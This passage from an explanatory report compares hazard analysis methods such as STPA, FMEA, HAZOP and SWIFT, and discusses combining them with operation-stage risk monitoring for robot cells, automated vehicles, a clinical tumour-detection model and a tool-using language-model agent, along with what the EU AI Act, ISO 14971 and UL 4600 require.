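Each method found both software and component hazards that the other missed, although STPA is supposed to be strong on software and FMEA on components. Only the STPA analyst listed automatic braking caused by a false signal from the brake controller, while only the FMEA analyst listed a failure to switch to manual braking and an attacker who poses as one of the sensors. STPA produced more detailed causes, such as late messages. Neither analyst found any hazard due to human error, perhaps because drivers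 have little to do in this system. But each method had only one analyst, so personal experience could again explain much of the difference between the results.

A second method may find fewer new hazards if it directs analysts to the same kinds of problems as the first. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, applied STPA and HAZOP to driverless vehicles that carry containers around a port, on roads they share with lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP, and the two analyses took a similar amount of time. The teams found mostly similar scenarios, many involving commands that came too late or in the wrong order. HAZOP's guide words "early" and "late" direct analysts to these problems, as do STPA's categories. The teams had also exchanged some ideas while agreeing on a description of the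 system, which may have made their results more alike.

One important difference between HAZOP and STPA is that HAZOP analysts assume the intended design is safe, so they can overlook accidents in which nothing deviates from it. STPA covers these accidents. This is a good reason for a team that already uses HAZOP or FMEA to prefer STPA as its second method when the system includes a trained model.

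Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, also favour STPA. They prefer it to functional hazard analysis for systems made up of several interacting, software-intensive parts. In functional hazard analysis, analysts consider how each function of a system could fail and how serious the result would be. But a method that is worse overall can still find hazards that the better one misses, so a team able to use two methods needs to know how much the weaker one would add.

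Engineers who want to keep a traditional method can use it in sequence with others. Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026), in *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, did this for equipment that warns pilots when an aircraft is about to stall and, if necessary, pushes the nose down. They identified 8 failure conditions with a functional hazard analysis, 12 combinations of faults with fault trees for the two most severe conditions, and 31 unsafe control actions with STPA. Nine of the unsafe control actions had no counterpart in the other analyses.

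One failure condition can correspond to several unsafe control actions, so these numbers don't show that STPA found almost four times as many hazards as the functional analysis. It's also debatable how new some of the nine are. Nanda and colleagues credit STPA alone with finding that a sensor error could go unreported during extreme manoeuvres, but their functional analysis had already listed an unreported error in the same measurement and rated it catastrophic. STPA added the manoeuvre, which is useful for writing a requirement but doesn't make the hazard completely new.

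### The costs of combining methods

Analysts' time is the easiest resource to measure. At the clinic, the five people in the SWIFT workshop spent 10 person-hours and the five in the FMEA workshop spent 27.5, not counting lunch. The two facilitators added 4 hours for SWIFT and 11 for FMEA. Excluding the facilitators' time, running SWIFT after the FMEA would have added about 38 new risks at 3.8 an hour, compared with 2.6 an hour for the FMEA itself. Running the FMEA after SWIFT would have added about 49 at 1.8 an hour. The comparison is a little unfair to FMEA because that group also rated its risks and decided which ones needed further analysis.

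These figures leave out most of the work. The clinic already had its task diagram from an earlier study, and nobody counted the hours researchers spent matching the lists. Reducing the risks would have taken more time, and nine of the ten participants thought even the workshops were too short. A team can save time by limiting the second method to the most serious outcomes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which recommends STPA for the most advanced AI models, notes that analysts can start with the highest-priority losses and extend the analysis later.

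Duplicate entries are a fairly small problem. At the end of the defence project, 35 hazards were on both lists, but the auditors quickly matched entries with the same meaning. They had more trouble when one contractor wrote "human error" and the other listed a stressful workplace, poor training and inadequate manuals separately. If a team merges such entries carelessly, it can lose the more specific ones, which are easier to act on. Using the same numbered tasks for both methods, as the clinic did, makes duplicates easier to find. Nanda and colleagues linked hazards, fault combinations and requirements in a single software model. They report that this reduced the time spent reconciling hazards with requirements by 30% over three rounds of testing, but they don't say how long it took to build the links.

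Ratings are harder to merge than descriptions. The SWIFT group picked its three most important risks, while the FMEA group rated likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, so their results can't be converted into each other. STPA has no rating step. Even on a common scale, teams may disagree. The two defence contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of their 35 shared hazards, and two hazards were rated negligible by one contractor and catastrophic by the other. Some of these differences came from the designs themselves, since one used more toxic materials. Two teams analysing the same design can merge their lists without ratings and then have one group rate every hazard on one scale, preferably with actual frequencies. Large disagreements are still worth examining, because the teams may have different accidents in mind.

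Keeping several analyses current also takes time, which doesn't show up in a one-day workshop. Suppose a supplier updates its model four times a year, and after each update five people spend two hours reviewing each analysis. One analysis then takes 40 person-hours a year, and three take 120. The team can reduce this by reviewing only the entries that an update affects, if someone has recorded which entries depend on the model. If the team doesn't have time for even that, it is safer to keep one analysis current than to let all three go out of date.

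Runtime monitors require a different kind of work. Engineers have to build, test and maintain software, and someone has to respond to its alarms. The simulations behind *ReSonAte*'s collision estimates were only part of that work. Monitors can be simpler, though. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey with 34 respondents to its questions on monitoring, the most common method was checking whether variables stay within set ranges, at 29%. A team can start with these checks for its most serious FMEA entries and add a more complex estimate only where a simple limit isn't enough. The most common response to a violation in the survey was to notify a human operator, so even a simple monitor may require staff available to respond to alarms.

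The greatest danger of using several methods is that people's confidence in the system can grow faster than its safety. Potts and colleagues warn that the structure of these methods can lead people to treat the results as highly reliable. Two analyses may look even more convincing, especially where they agree. But the two groups at the clinic both left out communication with GPs because they used the same diagram, so their agreement was not evidence that the communication worked.

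One remedy is to base the second analysis on different information, such as incident reports or interviews with people outside the team. Another, which Potts and colleagues recommend, is to record the issues a team sets aside and regularly review whether the analysis should include them. The FMEA group, for example, raised the broader problem of patients' understanding of their treatment, set it aside because it didn't fit the procedure, and then left it out of the results.

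### Hazards found and injuries prevented

These comparisons all count hazards, risks or requirements. None measures how many injuries a second method prevented, which depends on how serious the added hazards are and whether anyone acts on them. If the 38 risks that SWIFT added at the clinic were all minor delays, the 10 hours of staff time might have been better spent fixing one dosing problem. But the workshop was worth the time if even one of those risks could kill a patient.

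Potts and colleagues explain that better evidence is hard to get because, even if a clinic became safer after an analysis, it would be difficult to separate the effect of the analysis from the effects of everything else that had changed. An analysis may also have benefits that a count of hazards doesn't measure. Four of the five people in the FMEA workshop said that it had changed their understanding of the risks in their work, compared with one of the five in the SWIFT workshop.

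A pilot study at Google comes closer to measuring prevented harm. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of a service's reliability and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging for the effort involved, but it is a judgement made after the incidents, when the engineers could know which defects mattered. The study also concerned service failures rather than injuries, and no second team used FMEA for comparison.

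Few of the studies concern AI. The port vehicles drive themselves, but many of the scenarios that Heikkilä and colleagues found involve the timing and order of commands, which conventional software can also get wrong. Sulaman and colleagues chose a simple version of the object detector in their braking system. It is therefore still unclear how much a second method adds when the main problem is a neural network that fails to recognise people. Comparing hazard lists could also be harder for some AI systems. Rismani and colleagues note that people have traditionally used STPA where they agree on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crash. Two teams analysing an image generator may not agree on whether a loss of artistic diversity is a hazard.

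The comparisons also pair one design-stage method with another. Berezutskyi's claim that PTSR improves on FMEA alone is about pairing methods across the design and operation stages, but he didn't test it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that research on safety arguments for running systems generally makes little use of design-time verification results.

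*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates only the operation stage. In simulated drives with random traffic and faults, a monitor rejects commands that are safe at the moment but would prevent the car from finishing its route in time. Cars with the monitor completed more missions than cars without it. This comparison shows the value of adding the monitor to a faulty planner, but not how much a good FMEA would improve the monitor or whether a team with a good FMEA would have needed it.

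## When should both be used?

None of the published comparisons measures what a good FMEA and a risk estimate updated during operation achieve together, so a company has to decide whether it needs both based on how the methods work. The running estimate is worth adding only if the better action changes during operation and the machine can detect the change in time to act on it.

### Conditions that make the combination worthwhile

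Suppose a robotic arm can run fast or slowly. Running slowly prevents all injuries but costs €1 per cycle in lost production. At full speed, injuries cost an average of €10 per cycle when someone is near the arm, and €0.10 when nobody is, because the gripper sometimes throws a part across the hall. These figures are invented. If the sensors never miss anyone, the total costs per cycle are as follows.

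| Situation | Always fast | Always slow | Slow only when someone is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is near in 20% of cycles | €2.08 | €1.00 | €0.28 |
| Someone is near in 95% of cycles | €9.51 | €1.00 | €0.96 |
| Someone is near in 0.1% of cycles | €0.11 | €1.00 | €0.10 |
| Someone is near in 20% of cycles, but the arm is padded and injuries cost only €0.50 | €0.18 | €1.00 | €0.28 |

Adding operation-stage risk evaluation to FMEA is worthwhile only when the risk varies a lot and the harm is severe. When someone is near in 20% of cycles, reacting to them saves €0.72 per cycle compared with the better fixed setting. When people are almost always or almost never there, reacting saves less than €0.05 per cycle, which may not pay for the sensors. With the padded arm, slowing down costs more than the injuries it prevents.

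The machine also needs enough time to slow down before the arm hits the worker. Otherwise the plant pays for both the slowdown and the injury, and the cost rises to €2.28, more than with no monitoring. For the unpadded arm, the cheapest option is a fence that costs €0.05 per cycle and keeps everyone away from the arm and its flying parts. Adding a monitor to the fence would save almost nothing.

A company should set a limit on injuries first and compare costs only among the options that meet it. On cost alone, the sensors could miss up to 40% of the people and still be no worse than running the arm slowly all the time. At that miss rate, though, injuries would account for €0.88 of the €1.00 cost, whereas the slow arm injures nobody. A limit on injuries makes the tolerable miss rate far lower, as with the warehouse robots that could miss only one step in a thousand.

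Monthly reviews by people are useful under the same conditions, but over a longer period. The risk has to change over months, the records have to show the change, and somebody must have the authority to respond. These reviews cost much less than monitoring software, so even with a fenced robot it is worth checking occasionally whether workers prop the gate open.

### A robot cell with people nearby

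In a cell at a UK company, an operator places workpieces on a bench, and a robotic arm carries them to a spot welder and back. According to *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020), a safety analysis led to two sensors, a range finder and a light barrier. They trigger an emergency stop if a person approaches the welder or reaches into the workbench while the robot or welder is active. A complete fence wouldn't work because the operator and the arm share the bench.

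The design-stage analysis shows where people and machines can meet and what has to stop when they do. Before a stop is needed, a controller can respond more gradually. *YAP* (2020), a tool for deriving safety controllers from hazard analyses, uses a similar welding cell as its example. Its controller can switch to a different safety mode or turn on a warning display, for example when the operator comes close to the weld spot during welding.

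Another approach, known as speed and separation monitoring in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, is to vary the distance at which the robot reacts. Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. The arm moves at 1 metre per second, and the system needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 to stop the arm. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time and the arm about 0.3, so the protective zone must extend at least 1.1 metres, plus a margin for sensor errors. At a quarter of the speed, the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and the zone shrinks to about 0.36 metres. The large zones that fast movements require can get in the way of shared work (*Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, 2021).

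*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes software that uses operating data to propose the size of the zone. The software tracks where operators stand over time, separates people working at the cell from those just passing, and balances the robot's speed against the safety distance. People then review the proposal as part of the risk assessment, and the software doesn't change the robot's settings itself. That review is important because a map of usual positions barely shows rare ones, such as a technician kneeling behind the welder twice a year. Workers may also stand closer once the zone is smaller.

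Some researchers want a finer estimate of risk during operation. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) calculates the hazard level partly from the direction of the worker's head, but still considers a thorough risk assessment necessary before installation. In the UK cell, the light barrier already provides most of the protection, so the main benefit of a finer estimate would be that the robot stops less often.

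### An automated vehicle

Cars can't be kept apart from pedestrians, and the risk changes within seconds. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a US Department of Transportation report by Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), covers both the design and operation stages. It includes a hazard analysis of a concept robotaxi for cities and an analysis of disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving or a person takes over.

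Disengagement records and hazard analysis each provide information the other lacks. A disengagement record might show that a safety driver took over at a junction in the rain, but not what would have happened otherwise. A hazard analysis can supply the likely consequence, such as turning across oncoming traffic. The records show how often such situations occur, and may reveal a kind of junction the analysts hadn't considered. The counts need careful interpretation, because a nervous safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car.

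Removing the driver also changes the design-stage ratings. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) reports that the robotaxi company's hazard analysis draws on ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures in electronic systems. Engineers using the standard rate each hazard by probability, severity and controllability, meaning how well people can still avoid the harm. Without a driver, much of that control has to come from the car's own monitoring and response.

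Designers have to choose carefully what the car monitors. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs almost 15 metres to stop, so it can't stop in time after detecting the child. At 30 km/h it needs 6 metres. The useful signal is the row of parked vans, which the car can detect early enough to slow down. Designers can identify that signal in a design-stage analysis by working out what comes before the child appears.

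### A clinical model whose patients change

Mercolli and colleagues published an FMEA of a network that marks possible tumours. They gave their worst rating to a lack of robustness in the model, and relied on physicians to catch the errors. Suppose a hospital adopts such a network and finds that it misses 3% of large tumours and 15% of small ones. If a fifth of the tumours are small, the network misses 5.4% overall. The hospital then joins a screening programme, and the share of small tumours rises to 60%. The unchanged network now misses 10.2% overall.

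The hospital could try to detect this change by counting misses. With 50 tumours a month, it would expect 2.7 misses a month before the change and 5.1 after. An alarm set at six misses would go off by chance about once in 20 months, but would detect the change in only 40% of months, even if the physicians found every miss straight away. The change is much clearer in the number of small tumours, which rises from about 10 a month to 30, an increase that is obvious within weeks.

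The hospital learns from the FMEA that it should record tumour size, provided the team has written down that the network's error rate depends on it. The hospital can then have a second physician read every screening scan without doubling the work for all other patients. The best form of operation-stage evaluation here is a monthly table that somebody reads. Software that recalculates the risk every second would add nothing, because the mix of patients changes over weeks and a physician looks at each scan anyway.

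The hospital still has to investigate missed tumours individually in case they have something else in common, such as a new scanner.

### A language-model agent with access to tools

A customer-service agent might be able to read orders, send emails, issue refunds and delete accounts. These actions vary greatly in risk, and software can inspect each one before it takes effect. The agent can also usually take the safer option of waiting an hour for a person's approval, which a car can't do.

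As in a factory, the company should look for a simple guard first. If the agent rarely needs to delete accounts, the company can withhold that permission, and then it doesn't need a monitor to check whether a deletion is sensible. It can also cap refunds in the payment system, where the language model can't change the limit.

Approval works only if there are few requests. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a monitor refers 5% of them to a person for two minutes each, that person spends more than three hours a day on approvals and may stop reading the requests properly. If only refunds above €100 need approval, and there are ten a day, approvals take 20 minutes. An FMEA can help the company choose that limit because it links each action to its worst effect.

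Combinations of actions are harder to guard against. Reading a customer's address and sending an email are each harmless, but emailing that address to a stranger is a privacy breach. Analysts can find such sequences with STPA, which can identify hazards even when no single step has failed. The monitor then has to track what the agent has already read.

Little has been written about using both for agents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes how to get from one stage to the other for a tool that writes hazard analyses. Its STPA led to 21 principles for what the tool writes and 8 for the system around it, including protection against rules that change between runs. A specific point in the code enforces each principle. This is a good way to make sure a hazard analysis gets used, although logging every model call doesn't show that the answers were right. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for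 LLM Agents* (2026) cites both the STPA handbook and research on enforcing rules while an agent runs. A company deciding whether to pay for both stages would want records of how a deployed agent behaved with and without them, but such studies are hard to find.

### An order of work for a small team

A team of two or three people can't do everything at once, and some steps depend on the results of others.

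1. Start with a broad pass over the whole task, using what-if questions or STPA. This shows which parts deserve closer study. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends a pilot in which one or two people cover a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. The team would compare the results with those of its current techniques, and repeat the STPA after adding safeguards to check whether they work.
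2. Do an FMEA of the parts whose failure could cause the most serious harm. For the welding cell, these would include the two safety sensors but probably not the display that counts finished pieces.
3. Rate each FMEA row twice, for the best and the worst conditions the system will meet. If an emergency brake's late reports get an occurrence rating of 3 by day and 8 at night, the team should monitor the light or design for night-time throughout. An overheated processor that gets a 2 both times needs its ordinary self-test, but no estimate that varies with conditions.
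4. Fix a rhythm of reviews, for example a monthly look at the counts and a yearly look at the whole analysis, as well as the events that reopen it early. Hamidović (2026), in *Managing Risks Throughout the Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a conceptual framework without empirical tests, adds that retraining needs validation and approval, and that the plan should cover the system's retirement. A retired customer-service agent whose passwords still work is a hazard that nobody is watching.

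If money is short, the continuous risk estimate should be dropped first. Its main benefit is usually performance, and a machine can run without it at cautious fixed settings, but more slowly. The estimate is also expensive to maintain, because each update to the model can make its probabilities wrong. Dropping it is safe only if the company returns to the cautious settings. Keeping the higher speed without the estimate would be the worst option. Simple sensors that stop the machine, such as a light barrier, should stay.

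Next, the team could list minor failures without rating them. It should cut the broad pass and near-miss reporting last, since they can reveal hazards that are missing from the FMEA and therefore from the monitors.

### What law and standards require

The EU AI Act, ISO 14971 for medical devices and UL 4600 for autonomous products require work at both the design and operation stages, but let the company choose most of the methods.

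| | Before use | In use | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 | Analyse foreseeable risks, including misuse, and test against limits set in advance | Collect performance data throughout the system's life and use it in the risk analysis | The hazard method and the form of monitoring |
| ISO 14971 | Identify hazards, then estimate, evaluate and control the risks | Collect the information named in the plan and check that the controls work | The technique for each step |
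| UL 4600 | Build a safety case and keep a hazard log | Track safety performance indicators | The design process and the way of listing hazards |

The Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" through the whole life cycle, which includes evaluating further risks using data from monitoring after sale. According to the Commission's *Article 72* page, this monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and follow a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. Neither article mentions FMEA or STPA, and neither requires software that estimates risk from second to second. The Act requires the slower kind of operation-stage evaluation, in which people analyse data.

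Most of these duties haven't started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 9 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 72, but that article can have little practical effect before the later dates, because the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that a provider has to monitor against start only then. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

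The four cases fall under the Act in different ways:

- Robot cells count as machinery, which the 2026 regulation moved to a list of products that the Act mostly leaves to their own laws. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Articles 9 and 72 to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- Cars were already on that list.
- Medical devices stay directly under the Act where they count as high-risk. Their makers may combine its risk management and monitoring with the systems they already run under medical-device law.
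- For a language-model agent, the classification depends on the use. An agent that ranks job applicants is likely to be high-risk, while one that answers questions about refunds normally isn't.

Makers of medical devices already plan for both stages if they follow ISO 14971. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard's process applies to all phases of a device's life and includes software that is itself a medical device. SAI Global's *Understanding the Medical Device Risk Management Standard ISO 14971:2019* explains that the risk management plan sets out what information the maker will collect during and after production. The tumour network's plan would be the natural place to require a monthly count of small tumours.

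UL 4600 leaves companies the most freedom. Under the first edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), any reasonable way of listing hazards can be acceptable. The current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), has long lists of points to consider, and design teams are expected to add their own. A company can even define "safe" in its safety case, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, but must defend that definition with an argument and evidence.

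UL 4600 and the AI Act both require the company to consider overall risk as well as individual hazards. Suppose a robotaxi has 40 hazards, each expected to cause one accident per 10 million kilometres. Each might look acceptable alone, but together they would cause one every 250,000 kilometres. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks like this. An ordinary FMEA can't provide that total, because RPNs and priorities of High, Medium and Low don't add up to an overall risk, so the team needs actual frequencies, at least for the serious hazards.
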